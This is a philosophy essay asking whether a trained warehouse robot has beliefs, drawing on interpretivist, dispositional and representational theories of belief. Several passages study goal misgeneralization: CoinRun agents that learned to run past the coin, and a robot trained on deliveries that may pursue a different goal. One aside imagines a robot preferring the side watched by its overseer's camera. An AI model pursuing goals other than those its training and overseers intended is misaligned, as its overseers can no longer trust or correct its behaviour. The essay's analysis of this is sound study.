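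Neither of the 1990 essays lists speech as a separate condition. In *Turing's Test*, Davidson says that meaningful speech would satisfy us that a machine thinks. He adds that he does not believe anything else would be sufficient, but that he has no argument for this. Therefore, if a speechless robot had a long history among real objects, many skills and competing aims, and behaved in ways that made sense by our standards, the only argument against its having beliefs would be the one in *Rational Animals*. That argument would exclude the robot because it had never interpreted anyone's words and so, according to Davidson, could have no idea of being wrong.

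## The view that belief is a pattern in behaviour

Davidson held that the only way to find out whether a device has beliefs is to interpret what it does, but he set a standard for that behaviour that only speakers could meet. Other philosophers keep his method but lower the standard. For them, the warehouse robot believes that the package is behind screen A if attributing this belief to it, along with others like it, makes good sense of what the robot does and would do. The robot doesn't need language to meet this standard, and nobody has to look inside it.

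### The intentional stance

The best-known version comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who uses physics to work out what will happen to an overheated pot takes the physical stance. Someone who expects an alarm clock to ring at the time on its dial takes the design stance. She assumes that it will work as designed and ignores the springs or chips inside. Someone playing against a chess computer takes the intentional stance if she treats it as a rational player that wants to win and knows which moves would lose a rook. This works better against the computer than the other two stances, which are not much use there.

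To take the intentional stance towards an agent, we work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose. We then predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. The main rule for attributing beliefs is to assume that the agent believes the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as an illusion or a trick, and that explanation usually involves many true beliefs.

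An overseer can follow these steps with the warehouse robot. She assumes that it wants the package and that it believes the package is behind A, because its camera recorded the package going there. She therefore expects it to drive to A. If she blocks the aisle with a pallet, she expects a detour. If somebody secretly moves the package to B, she still expects the robot to go to A, because it hasn't seen the move. She can make all these predictions from the same assumptions, without knowing anything about the network's weights.

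Dennett thought such predictions pick out something real. He imagined Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth and so don't need to think about beliefs. A human hears Mrs Gardner tell her husband on the phone to buy wine on his way home with the boss. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the route. A Martian who sees only particles would miss that Mr Gardner could have driven home in countless other ways with the same result. The robot, too, could reach A by countless sequences of wheel movements, and "it believes the package is behind A" applies whichever one it uses.

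On this account, any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance is a believer, and its beliefs are those that the most predictive interpretation attributes to it. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne points out that Dennett's interpreter uses our everyday methods, but with better concentration and no slips, whereas Davidson's radical interpreter uses methods that we don't use on each other in everyday life. *True Believers* applies the everyday methods to mammals, birds and even clams, so Dennett's interpreter doesn't need a system to speak before attributing beliefs to it.

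Dennett also has an answer to Davidson's question about which description of the oak captures the dog's belief. In his example, a diner asks for baked beans, and the waiter asks how many. The question is funny because the diner's desire never included a number. People constantly have to put their beliefs and desires into words, and the words are often more exact than the states they report. If so, the dog may have a belief even though we can't find a sentence that fits it exactly, because the sentences may be too precise.

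### Dispositions without an interpreter

Dispositionalists reach a similar result without mentioning an interpreter. The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire together in *Inquiry* (1984), in a passage Stanley quotes in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

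Stalnaker added a causal condition, that a believer's state must be one it would be in, under optimal conditions, only if what it believes were true, and because it was true. Tree rings indicate a tree's age in much this way, but they don't steer the tree towards anything it wants. The robot's readiness to drive to A seems to meet both conditions, since under good conditions it arises only when a package has gone behind A, and it leads the robot to the package.

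Stalnaker holds that a belief's content is the set of possible situations in which it is true, however the agent stores it. Two agents could therefore share a belief even if their internal workings had nothing in common. Stanley points out that this account allows only one mathematical truth, because every mathematical truth is true in all possible situations, so anyone who knows that 0 = 0 knows all of mathematics. This is a serious problem for a theory of human belief, but it hardly matters for a robot that only has to tell whether a package is behind A or behind B.

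Ruth Barcan Marcus, an American logician, wanted a theory of belief that would include dogs and infants. Richard (2013) explains in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible* that she thought an agent believes something if, given its desires, needs and surroundings, it is disposed to act as if that thing were so. She judged rationality by whether the agent's behaviour is coherent. On this view, someone who says she loves her partner but treats him badly is irrational, even if she has made no logical mistake. A robot that lights the lamp for B but drives to A shows a similar incoherence without saying anything.

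Richard is sympathetic but thinks the definition leaves something out. He uses the fable of the dog that crosses a stream with meat in its mouth, sees the reflection, snaps at what looks like a second piece and loses the first. We can't predict what the dog will do from its wants, its surroundings and the facts about the meat, because it is disposed to hold on to the meat it feels and to snap at the meat it sees, which are the same piece. Richard concludes that a disposition to act on an object depends partly on how the agent is in contact with it, and that this contact need not involve anything like a sentence. A warehouse robot with two cameras might fetch a package that one camera had followed, yet treat the same package as new when the other camera detected it. To describe what the robot believes about the package, we'd have to mention the cameras as well as the robot's movements.

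### Schwitzgebel's belief*

Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, defends a claim these views share, which he calls superficialism. It holds that what an agent believes depends entirely on facts near the surface, such as how it behaves and would behave. The underlying machinery matters only because it produces the behaviour. Schwitzgebel compares belief to personality. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but anyone with the same pattern of dispositions would be just as much an extravert, however different the brain.

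Schwitzgebel's main argument appeals to why we care what others believe. Suppose we discovered that some of our friends had an unusual inner architecture but acted, felt and reasoned exactly as believers do. We could say that they "schmelieve" things and keep "believe" for everyone else. We would then need a third word for what the two groups share, and this would be the useful word, since we could use it to say what a friend was likely to do and feel. He thinks it would mean what we already meant, or should have meant, by "believe".

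The argument is persuasive for friends who differ from us only in their wiring, but it is harder to accept in a case from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, which Byrne discusses. A computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The computer stores a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do given each possible past and present stimulation, and it makes the body do the same. Peacocke concluded that the body has no propositional attitudes, but Byrne finds this debatable. A warehouse robot could work the same way, looking up a wheel movement for every possible sequence of camera images. Someone who denies that such a robot has beliefs must think that how an agent produces its behaviour matters, at least in extreme cases.

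For Schwitzgebel, the pattern of belief includes conscious experience, such as a feeling of surprise or an inner voice, and dispositions to draw conclusions, as well as behaviour. An agent with no experience could match only part of this pattern, so it would at best be an in-between case. He therefore introduces a second term for robots, belief*. A system has a belief* if it has the right behavioural dispositions and the right dispositions to move between states that we can define through behaviour. Saying that a system has a belief* does not imply that it is conscious.

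Schwitzgebel's example is a nurse's assistant robot that stores pills in a drawer. Someone moves the pills while it is away, and at pill time it rolls to the old drawer. We would naturally say it thinks the pills are still there. A sophisticated robot would also do other things that fit this description, such as telling people the pills were in the drawer, asking whether somebody had moved them, and searching or calling for help instead of holding out an empty hand to the patient. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will find such talk too useful to avoid and the asterisk too awkward to pronounce, and that "belief" will gradually change its meaning. He expects that asking whether the robot *really* believes will then sound like a philosopher's quibble.

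The prediction is about how people will speak, so it could come true even if robots have no beliefs in the present sense of the word. Schwitzgebel says that in our current language such robots would be in-between believers at best. Belief* is still useful to an overseer, who can ask whether the warehouse robot has it without first deciding whether the robot is conscious.

The warehouse robot has only part of the nursing robot's pattern, since it cannot tell anyone where the package is or ask who moved it. It can still go to the right screen from any starting point, search the other screen if the package is missing, and avoid driving to the loading bay with nothing to deliver. Schwitzgebel (2017) argues in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* that sincerely endorsing a claim is not enough for belief, because a full believer must also "walk the walk". He had people in mind, but the point favours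 an agent that can only act. An overseer could reasonably say the robot believed* that the package was behind A if it did all these things reliably, but not if it merely drove towards whatever its camera last pointed at.

### Thermostats

Critics object that this view counts far too many things as believers. Dennett raised the objection himself, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. We could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and it would behave exactly as predicted. He excluded the lectern because we already knew it would stay put, so the intentional stance gave us no new predictive power.

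A thermostat is harder to exclude, because it responds to its surroundings. It turns the boiler off when the room is warm enough, so we could describe it as believing that the room is warm. Dennett was willing to grant the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but thought they had very little content. The same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment, so nothing in its organisation makes its states about heat.

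Dennett then imagined engineers improving the thermostat. They give it an eye that can spot people shivering and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold. It chooses its own fuel and finds the cheapest dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without internal changes, and makes its states more definitely about temperature and this room. Eventually we find it natural to say that it has beliefs about heat. Dennett insisted that there is "no magic moment" at which beliefs appear, because people differ from thermostats only in degree, though enormously.

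This suggests a way to place the warehouse robot on the scale. Suppose an engineer connects its network to the cameras and wheels of a machine that fetches suitcases at an airport, and the network works just as well there. Its states would then be about something like "the thing that went out of sight over there", and "package" would just be our word for that thing. If the network failed at the airport because it relied on how packages in particular slide, tip or get stuck, we would have more reason to attribute beliefs about packages to the robot. In either case, the robot would rank well above the thermostat.

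Dennett's reply is a problem for anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer about whether a robot has beliefs. If belief comes in degrees, down to the simplest systems, the overseer must instead ask how many beliefs the robot has, how definite they are and how useful they are to her. She also learns little from being told that a robot has beliefs if a thermostat has them too, so the interesting differences between agents must lie in something other than whether they have beliefs.

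In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett proposes a stricter test, the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but "it wanted food and did what it thought would get it" does. Explaining the animal's behaviour by belief and desire therefore unites cases that would otherwise need separate mechanical explanations. A thermostat always closes its switch through the same simple mechanism, so explaining its behaviour by belief adds no further unity.

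The unity condition would exclude a robot that always finds the package by keeping its camera pointed at a screen, and favour one that reaches packages by many routes and recovers from many kinds of interruption. But an engineer might find a single circuit in the second robot that explains all of these successes and nothing else. On a strict reading of the condition, the robot would then no longer count as having beliefs, because someone had come to understand it better. Dennett wanted to avoid this result, since he thought it intolerable that an agent could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one.

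### Different beliefs, same choice

A more serious difficulty for the behavioural views is that the same behaviour can fit different beliefs if the desires also differ. These views all accept that beliefs help to explain an action only along with desires, needs, wants and circumstances, and Marcus listed this among the points of general agreement in *Some Revisionary Proposals About Belief and Believing*. A man who carries an umbrella may believe that it will rain and want to stay dry, or he may believe that it will stay fine and want to look like a banker.

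The warehouse robot gives an exact example. Suppose it has to choose between the screens, and let *p* be its probability that the package is on the right, behind B. Let *V*<sub>R</sub> be the value to the robot of a package it collects on the right, and *V*<sub>L</sub> the value of one it collects on the left. If it maximises expected value, it goes right when

$$p\,V_R > (1-p)\,V_L$$

An overseer sees the robot go right. The robot may be confident that the package is there, or it may have no idea where the package is but value packages on the right nine times as much as packages on the left, perhaps because the overseer's camera is on that side.

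| Reading | Probability of right | Value on the right | Value on the left | Expected value of going right | Expected value of going left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, no preference | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Uncertain, prefers the right | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The last two columns match, so the overseer cannot separate the readings by making the right-hand route use more battery. Offering the robot a look behind the screens before it sets off doesn't separate them either. With perfect information, either robot would expect a value of 1 instead of 0.9, so each would give up to 0.1 of that value for the look. Imperfect evidence doesn't help either. If a sensor that is accurate 80% of the time indicates the left, the odds on the right fall to a quarter, from 9 to 2.25 for the first robot and from 1 to 0.25 for the second. The second robot's ninefold preference brings the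 comparison back to 2.25, so both still go right.

She can help tell the two robots apart by putting a package in plain view on each side. The first robot would have no reason to favour either side, while the second would go right. Alternatively, she could install two pads, the first of which charges the robot's battery if the hidden package is on the right, and the second if it is on the left. The first robot would choose the first pad, while the second robot would have no reason to prefer either.

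The second test follows an idea from the American statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage considered an agent that ranks every possible act, where an act assigns an outcome to each way the world might be. The ranking must satisfy several axioms, one of which requires that if two acts have the same outcome in some situation, replacing it with another outcome in both acts never changes which act the agent prefers. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms, exactly one set of probabilities, combined with a scale of values for outcomes, represents the agent as always preferring the act with the higher expected value. The scale is fixed except for its zero and its unit.

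Savage's method yields one set of probabilities from preferences alone, but it needs a very rich set of preferences. They must rank even acts that nobody could arrange, such as collecting a package from the right if it is on the left. A robot that only ever drives to one of two screens reveals a tiny part of such a ranking.

Savage's probabilities are also unique only if each outcome has the same value however the world turns out to be, and no choice can test that assumption. Suppose that everything, including a battery charge, is worth nine times as much to the robot when the package is on the right. A robot that thought left and right equally likely would then choose the right-hand pad, just as a robot confident that the package was on the right would. We can replace the robot's probabilities with any others that give zero to exactly the same situations, adjust the values in each remaining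 situation to compensate, and get the same preferences over every act. It would be strange for a robot to value battery charge in this way, and we may reasonably ignore the possibility, but we would then be relying on a view about what agents are like that we did not get from the robot's choices.

Savage's theorem also does not specify how an agent arrives at its preferences. Stalnaker or Dennett could accept this, because they do not think belief requires any particular inner process. Someone who thinks it does will say Savage showed only that the agent acts *as if* it had those probabilities.

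### Agents that make mistakes

Savage assumes that agents are perfectly consistent, which no trained robot is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, drops that assumption. It splits an agent into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour, well or badly. Many such pairs would fit the agent's behaviour, even if we knew what it would do in every situation.

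Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest pair of wants and way of acting on them doesn't reveal what an agent wants, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as any that fit its behaviour. In one, the agent is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does. In another, it wants the opposite and always chooses the worst available option. In a third, it wants nothing and simply behaves that way. To exclude these pairs, an observer has to assume something about how the agent's behaviour relates to its wants, which more observation will not supply. Since a false belief is one way for an agent to fall short of what it wants, the result affects beliefs as well as preferences. Researchers who recover a world model from an agent's behaviour avoid the problem by taking its goals as known.

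Dennett openly makes the required assumption. His method assigns an agent both the beliefs and the desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and lowers the standard of rationality only when the agent's conduct requires it. For animals, he could appeal to evolution, which has favoured those that believe and want roughly what they should. For a robot, the natural substitute is training, but training can reward one thing and produce an agent that pursues another. The warehouse robot may therefore not want to deliver packages, even though it was rewarded for deliveries.

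### The agent that ran past the coin

Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave a clear example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps from left to right through a level, avoiding obstacles, to reach a coin. The researchers trained agents on many levels with the coin always at the far right, then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents still jumped the obstacles skilfully, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

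Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned the wrong goal. Someone who credits the warehouse robot with beliefs might say instead that the agents wanted the coin and falsely believed it was at the end. Both readings predict the same run, and they also agree on every training level, where reaching the end and reaching the coin were the same thing.

By Dennett's rule, an agent that wants coins should come to know about one that appears right in front of it. If it runs past the coin, the false-belief reading therefore needs a special explanation of the agent's ignorance. One possible explanation is that the network learned to recognise a coin only when it is next to the wall at the end of a level. The agent would then have failed to recognise the coin, as a person might fail to recognise a friend in an unexpected place.

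Several further tests would help to separate the readings:

- Remove the coin from the level altogether. If the agent's behaviour never depends on whether a coin is present or where it is, a belief about coins does no work in explaining that behaviour. The agent would also fail the test for acceptance, a behavioural stand-in for belief that requires it to act differently had it observed otherwise.
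- Build a level that branches near the start, with a coin next to a wall on one branch and an identical wall without a coin on the other. An agent that wants coins should choose the first branch even if it recognises coins only beside walls. An agent that wants to reach the end has no reason to prefer either.
- Let the game continue after the agent reaches an end with no coin. An agent that expected a coin there and wanted it should go back and search. An agent that had wanted only to reach the end should stay.
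- Reverse the level so that the end is on the left. An agent that still runs right was not aiming for the end either, and may have had no goal beyond moving in one direction.

The third test is the weakest. In training, the agent never reached an empty end, so it had no chance to learn to search, and it might stand still there even if it had wanted the coin. More training would not show what the agent had wanted, either. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often. Those levels may have corrected a belief about where coins are, or they may have replaced one goal with another.

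As with the robot that drove to the wrong screen, an overseer needs to know which reading is right before she can choose a remedy. She could learn a lot from the branching level if she assumes that the agent generally acts on what it can see. But both readings might still fit the results of every test she could devise equally well. Dennett accepted that there may then be no further fact about what the agent believes. Anyone who thinks that something inside the network must still settle the question no longer holds that belief is a pattern in behaviour.

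## The view that belief is an inner representation that guides action

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an inner state that stands for it and plays the right role in the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of mind probably accept the bulk of this view. Representationalists have a reason to doubt that Peacocke's brainless body, controlled by a computer on Mars, has beliefs, because the list stored in the computer may contain no such states.

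This view gives an overseer a reason to examine an agent's internal states as well as its behavior. Suppose an engineer examined the agent that ran past the coin and found a state that correctly represented the coin's position as the agent passed it. She would have good reason to reject the idea that the agent falsely believed the coin was at the end of the level. But she would first need to know what makes a state in a network represent anything, and how such a state could be wrong.

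### A map to steer by

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described a belief as a "map by which we steer". A map can be accurate or inaccurate, and a traveller can use it to choose a route, but neither requires words. Steering also requires a destination, which corresponds to what the agent wants. Ramsey's *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, was an early attempt to model rigorously how beliefs and desires together produce actions, and *Materialism, Then and Now* (2020) puts this interaction at the core of the mind.

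Ramsey's remark about maps comes from a discussion of general beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) explains that he thought nobody could steer by an infinite map, so a belief about every case of some kind, past and future, could not be part of a map. In *General Propositions and Causality*, written in 1929, Ramsey treated such a belief as a rule for judging: "if I meet an F I shall regard it as a G". Someone else can refuse to adopt the rule but cannot strictly deny it, because it does not state a fact.

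The Australian philosopher David Armstrong developed this view into a theory in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973). He held that a belief about a particular matter is a structure in the believer's mind that maps reality, and that a general belief is a disposition to extend the map in a regular way.

In the warehouse robot, "the package is behind A" would be an entry on the map. An engineer would look for it in the network's activations, which change from moment to moment. "Packages stay where they are when out of sight" would be a disposition to keep such entries in place. That disposition would depend on the network's weights, which may not change while the robot works. The engineer could therefore search the activations for a state that represents the permanence of packages and find none, even if the robot never lost track of a package.

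Ramsey did not think every believer needs an inner map. He said that a chicken that has had unpleasant meals of a certain kind of caterpillar, and now avoids that kind, believes such caterpillars are poisonous. He identified this belief with the chicken's disposition to avoid them, so dispositionalists can cite him in support of their view too. Armstrong did require a structure inside the believer, at least for beliefs about particular things.

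### The robot and the shadow

Suppose that a pattern of activation in the robot's network, P, comes on when a package is within reach and makes the robot lower its gripper. One evening the low sun casts a pillar's shadow on the floor. The shadow is dark and oblong like a package, so P comes on and the robot lowers and closes its gripper, although no package is there.

If a state stands for whatever causes it, P stands for "package or oblong shadow", because both cause it. On this theory, P was right, although we would like to say that it stood for a package and was wrong. No state could ever be wrong, because its cause would always be part of what it stood for.

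Dretske's solution was to look at how the state came to control behaviour. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out his conditions for an action:

1. Internal states of some type correlate with a feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in those states.
3. It learns this partly because the states correlate with that feature.

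Butlin's example is a bird that pecks at things as it explores. Its visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in view. The pellets taste good, so the bird learns to peck when in that state. From then on it uses the state as an indicator of red pellets, and Dretske was willing to say that the bird, when in that state, believes there are red pellets in front of it. The state's correlation with red pellets helps to explain why it now causes pecking, so the bird pecks partly because of what the state is about.

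The robot's history is similar. P came on when the robot was near packages, lowering the gripper at those times led to reward, and training strengthened the connection between P and lowering the gripper. This gave P the function of indicating packages, and P does not perform that function when it comes on in response to a shadow.

But in training, P also correlated with dark oblong shapes, because the packages were dark and oblong. A shadow would also have triggered P during training if the sun had been low enough. P's correlation with packages does not alone explain why its function is to indicate packages rather than dark oblongs.

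The American philosopher Ruth Millikan offered a way to decide what an inner state stands for in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). A heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, and this is why animals still have them. On her account, an inner state and the mechanisms that use it similarly survive because of what they have achieved together, and the state stands for the condition that had to hold for them to achieve it. The gripper earned reward by closing on packages and would have earned none by closing on a dark patch of floor. P therefore stands for a package within reach, and it was wrong when the shadow triggered it.

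Karen Neander, who also based content on selection, would probably have disagreed. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe her account of toads. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and toads with these states caught more flies. Neander held that the states represent small, dark, moving objects rather than flies, because their function is to respond to such objects. By the same reasoning, P represents a dark oblong. P was therefore accurate about the shadow, and the robot was just unlucky that this dark oblong was not a package.

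The disagreement matters most for an agent with only one way of detecting things. If P also switched on when the robot felt a package's weight in the dark, and switched off when the gripper closed on nothing, "dark oblong" would no longer describe what P responds to. Neander's account would then also favour something closer to "package".

Shadows in training would raise a further problem. Suppose the robot earned 10 for each package, lost 1 for each empty grip and earned nothing for keeping its gripper up. Let *q* be the share of P's activations that packages caused, with shadows causing the rest. On average, lowering the gripper when P was on earned

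$$10q - (1-q) = 11q - 1$$

This average is positive whenever *q* is above 1/11. At *q* = 0.2 it is 1.2, so training would preserve the connection even though a shadow set off P four times out of five. In 1981 Dretske held that a state carries the information that a package is present only if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability of a package is 1. Here that probability is only 0.2, so P would not carry that information. Millikan's account allows a state to have a function it seldom performs, so P could still stand for a package and be wrong 80% of the time.

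It seems odd to say that a well-trained robot has a belief that is usually false. We might instead say that P stands for "there may be a package here", which would make it right about nearly every shadow. The record of rewards fits both readings, but the robot's other uses of P could help us choose between them. The robot is treating the package's presence as a possibility if its cameras keep scanning for the package while the gripper goes down, and as settled if they stop as soon as P comes on.

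In *Belief and Knowledge*, Carruthers argues that the apparent strength of a belief is best explained by its content. An animal's belief can include an inner quantity that represents how likely something is by varying with the likelihood. He says that almost all animals researchers have studied represent likelihood this way. If the robot did too, an engineer might find one quantity in the network that varied with the chance of a package and another that varied with its position.

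### Is training by reward a kind of selection?

Millikan's clearest cases come from evolution, but the robot's network has no ancestors that survived and reproduced. Something can also persist because of its effects without having a function. In Butlin's example, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who comes to mend it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea argued in 2018 that learning from feedback creates functions much as natural selection does, because both build complex systems that achieve the same results in varied circumstances. Butlin applies this to artificial networks, where training preserves the combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes the others. The learning algorithm itself also has a function because people designed it to do this, whereas the leaking hose has no comparable origin.

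Goldstein and Levinstein note that mutations occur at random, while a training algorithm changes the weights in the direction that reduces error. They think this difference doesn't affect content, and they seem to be right. If a breeder could direct mutations towards sharper sight, the resulting eyes would still be for seeing.

A more serious question is what the training selected for. A second robot might have learned by copying a human demonstrator, with training that preserved whatever made its movements more like hers. It has a state just like P, but training preserved that state because it helped predict where she would reach. If she sometimes reached for shadows by mistake, a network that did the same was doing what its training selected for. On Millikan's approach, then, two robots could move identically while their states had different contents. One might reply that the demonstrator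 was reaching for packages, and that the robot's state gets its function from her purpose. This reply must explain how a purpose in her mind becomes a function in the robot's network, since only her movements entered the training data.

Butlin also distinguishes these robots, but in terms of agency rather than representation. He begins with AlexNet, a 2012 network that labels pictures. One of its internal patterns might correlate with pictures of pandas and cause the label "panda", and training would have preserved the connection because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three of Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't pursue any goal. Butlin concludes that the conditions aren't sufficient for agency, and that an agent's learning must also be sensitive to how its outputs affect what happens next. AlexNet's label for one picture doesn't affect which picture it receives next. The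 warehouse robot, however, learns to drive round a screen because of what it can then pick up, although driving round the screen earns no reward in itself.

On this account, a network that learned purely by copying a reward-trained robot would not be an agent, however well it copied. Butlin, like Davidson, considers an agent's history essential, but he doesn't require the agent to keep learning. A reward-trained robot remains an agent after engineers freeze its weights, because its actions still result from the right sort of process. Dretske, by contrast, wrote in 1993 that nothing artificial could be genuinely intelligent, because genuine intelligence has to be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks five years earlier.

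### Inner sentences and inner maps

An agent with beliefs can also combine them. Fodor thought this requires sentences inside the agent, in a "language of thought" that every member of the species is born with. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the idea to a spreadsheet. When someone types 4 into cell A1, the computer records this as a formula in its own code. If column B is set to twice column A, the computer produces another formula that puts 8 in B1. The computer does not speak or understand English, but its formulas have parts that its rules operate on.

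Fodor argued that thinking uses inner sentences because anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. Inner sentences would explain this, since both thoughts would be built from the same parts. If thoughts had no parts in common, the ability would need some other explanation. The same argument applies to a robot that can represent a red package behind A and a blue one behind B, and can also represent them the other way round.

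Elisabeth Camp and other philosophers have argued that maps can do this too. To represent the packages the other way round, a map-like system only has to swap two markers. Changing a map also updates some consequences automatically. If the robot moves the marker for a shelf two metres towards the door, the shelf's distance from the charger and its direction from screen A change at once. A robot with stored sentences must work out each consequence separately. It may miss some and end up with sentences that contradict one another, whereas a single map can't easily put the shelf in two places. If the robot acted as though the shelf were in two places, that would suggest it had inner sentences or more than one map.

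A map's layout does not determine which place it is a map of. If the company built a second warehouse to the same plan, the robot's map would fit both equally well. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that something besides structure is needed to determine which warehouse the map represents. Causal history is an obvious candidate, since a photograph that looks just like both identical twins is a photograph only of the one who was in front of the camera.

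Some information is hard to put on a map. The encyclopedia's example is "there are some lakes east of the mountain", which leaves open how many lakes there are, what shape they are and where they lie. The robot has the same problem with "there is exactly one package, and it is behind A or behind B", because a marker has to go in one place or the other. The robot could instead shade each place at 0.5, to show that a package is as likely to be there as not. But the same shading would be correct if each screen had its own independent 50% chance of hiding a package. When the robot looks behind A and finds nothing, it should become certain of B if there is exactly one package, but stay at 0.5 if the two chances are independent. The shaded map doesn't determine which update is right, but an inner sentence does when combined with the rule that if one of two alternatives is false, the other is true.

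A defender of maps can give the robot several complete maps, each with a probability. If there is exactly one package, the robot needs two maps at 0.5 each. If the chances are independent, it needs four at 0.25, including one with both packages and one with none. In each case, the robot gets the right answer by discarding every map that shows a package behind A. The engineers' belief state works like this when each hidden state is a complete arrangement of the warehouse. But ten packages, each behind one of two screens, require 1,024 maps, and twenty require more than a million, whereas the sentence "one of the twenty is damaged" is still short. Adding maps won't help with "every package that ever goes behind a screen stays there", for the reason Ramsey gave.

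### Where thought without words might stop

Even a creature with the right inner states might need a public language to think certain things. José Luis Bermúdez argued in *Thinking Without Words* (2003) that animals and infants have beliefs and can reason, but cannot think about thoughts.

Bermúdez thought that a speechless creature could reason in ways that resemble logic. It can register the package as absent from A, which is a fact about that place, without denying the thought that the package is behind A. If it has also learned that absence from A goes with presence at B, it can go to B. It then gets the same result as eliminating an alternative, without using "or" or "not".

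To consider whether a thought is true or follows from another, however, a thinker must hold it in mind in a form that makes its structure clear. Bermúdez argued that only sentences of a public language allow this. Maps and images don't display the logical structure of a thought, and thinkers can't inspect the inner sentences Fodor described, if they exist. A creature without language therefore cannot attribute beliefs to others or assess its own reasoning. Bermúdez agrees with Davidson that the concept of belief requires language, but he denies that a creature needs the concept to have beliefs.

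Engineers can test this limit in machines because they can connect a network to its own internal states. Suppose they train part of the robot's network to predict when P will be wrong and to make the robot look again. Bermúdez could say that this part merely reacts to P and does not consider whether anything is true. His opponents would ask what else is required to consider whether something is true, and whether it must involve words.

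*The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026), a conference abstract, uses the language of thought to argue that belief is very widespread among animals. It proposes that an animal with beliefs must have some representations with a language-like structure, and must form, store and update them roughly as humans do. As evidence of this structure, it cites work on logical inference in a grey parrot, chimpanzees and baboons, and tentative evidence of abstract representation in bees. On how beliefs change, it mentions effort justification, a form of cognitive dissonance observed in several species. The abstract concludes that the lower boundary of belief is fuzzy, because an animal may have some signs of belief but not others.

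The proposal openly uses human minds as the standard for judging other minds. The abstract defends this by treating belief as a natural kind that we know best from the human case. This defence is weaker for robots than for animals. Animals share ancestors with us, which gives some reason to expect similar psychological laws, but a robot could store and update accurate information about packages without showing any cognitive dissonance. Someone who thinks beliefs are like maps would also object to requiring language-like structure, since a map can be false and guide action without it.

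### From representation to belief

Goldstein and Levinstein do not choose one theory of representation. They collect conditions from several and argue that large language models satisfy each of them. The same conditions give an engineer a list of things to check in the warehouse robot:

| Condition | Philosophers who proposed it | What to check in the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The state carries information | Dretske | Can a probe find the package's location from the activations in new trials? |
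| The state affects behaviour | Fodor | Does changing the state send the robot to the other screen? |
| The state takes part in reasonable inferences | Fodor | Does the robot use the state sensibly alongside other information, such as a blocked aisle? |
| The states share the structure of what they represent | Opie and O'Brien | Are the states for neighbouring places more alike than those for distant ones? |
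| Selection explains the state | Millikan, Neander | Did training preserve the state because it led to packages? |

A successful probe is not enough to show that a network represents something, because the probe may calculate the answer itself. In an example that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, a network learns to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. A clever probe might recover the moves from the network's activations, learn the rules and calculate the position of every piece, even if the network had no record of the board. Likewise, a probe could use traces of old camera images to calculate which screen hides the package. An intervention helps to rule this out, and researchers have performed one on the Othello network.

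Goldstein and Levinstein allow that the conditions come in degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of them to a small extent. They think belief requires stable dispositions to act as well as representation. They find the evidence about language models inconclusive on this point, because it is unclear whether the models' outputs are stable enough to count as pursuing goals. The evidence is clearer for the warehouse robot, which reliably fetches packages. But P may do nothing except lower the gripper, and on the standard picture a belief must be available for many inferences and for pursuing different goals.

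How far a robot meets this standard depends partly on how it learned. Butlin describes a method called Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the total future reward, *Q*, that will follow each action *a* in each state *s*. After acting, it receives an immediate reward *R*, finds itself in a new state *s′*, and moves its old estimate in the direction of the error:

$$R + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

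Here *a′* is the best action in the new state, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose that γ is 0.9, all the estimates start at 0, and the robot corrects half of each error. The robot finds a package behind A, picks it up and gets a reward of 10. The error is 10, so its estimate for picking up the package rises to 5. The next time it drives round A, it gets no immediate reward, but it reaches a state where the best action has an estimate of 5. The error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its estimate for driving round A rises to 2.25. A single reward eventually raises the estimates for the steps that led to it.

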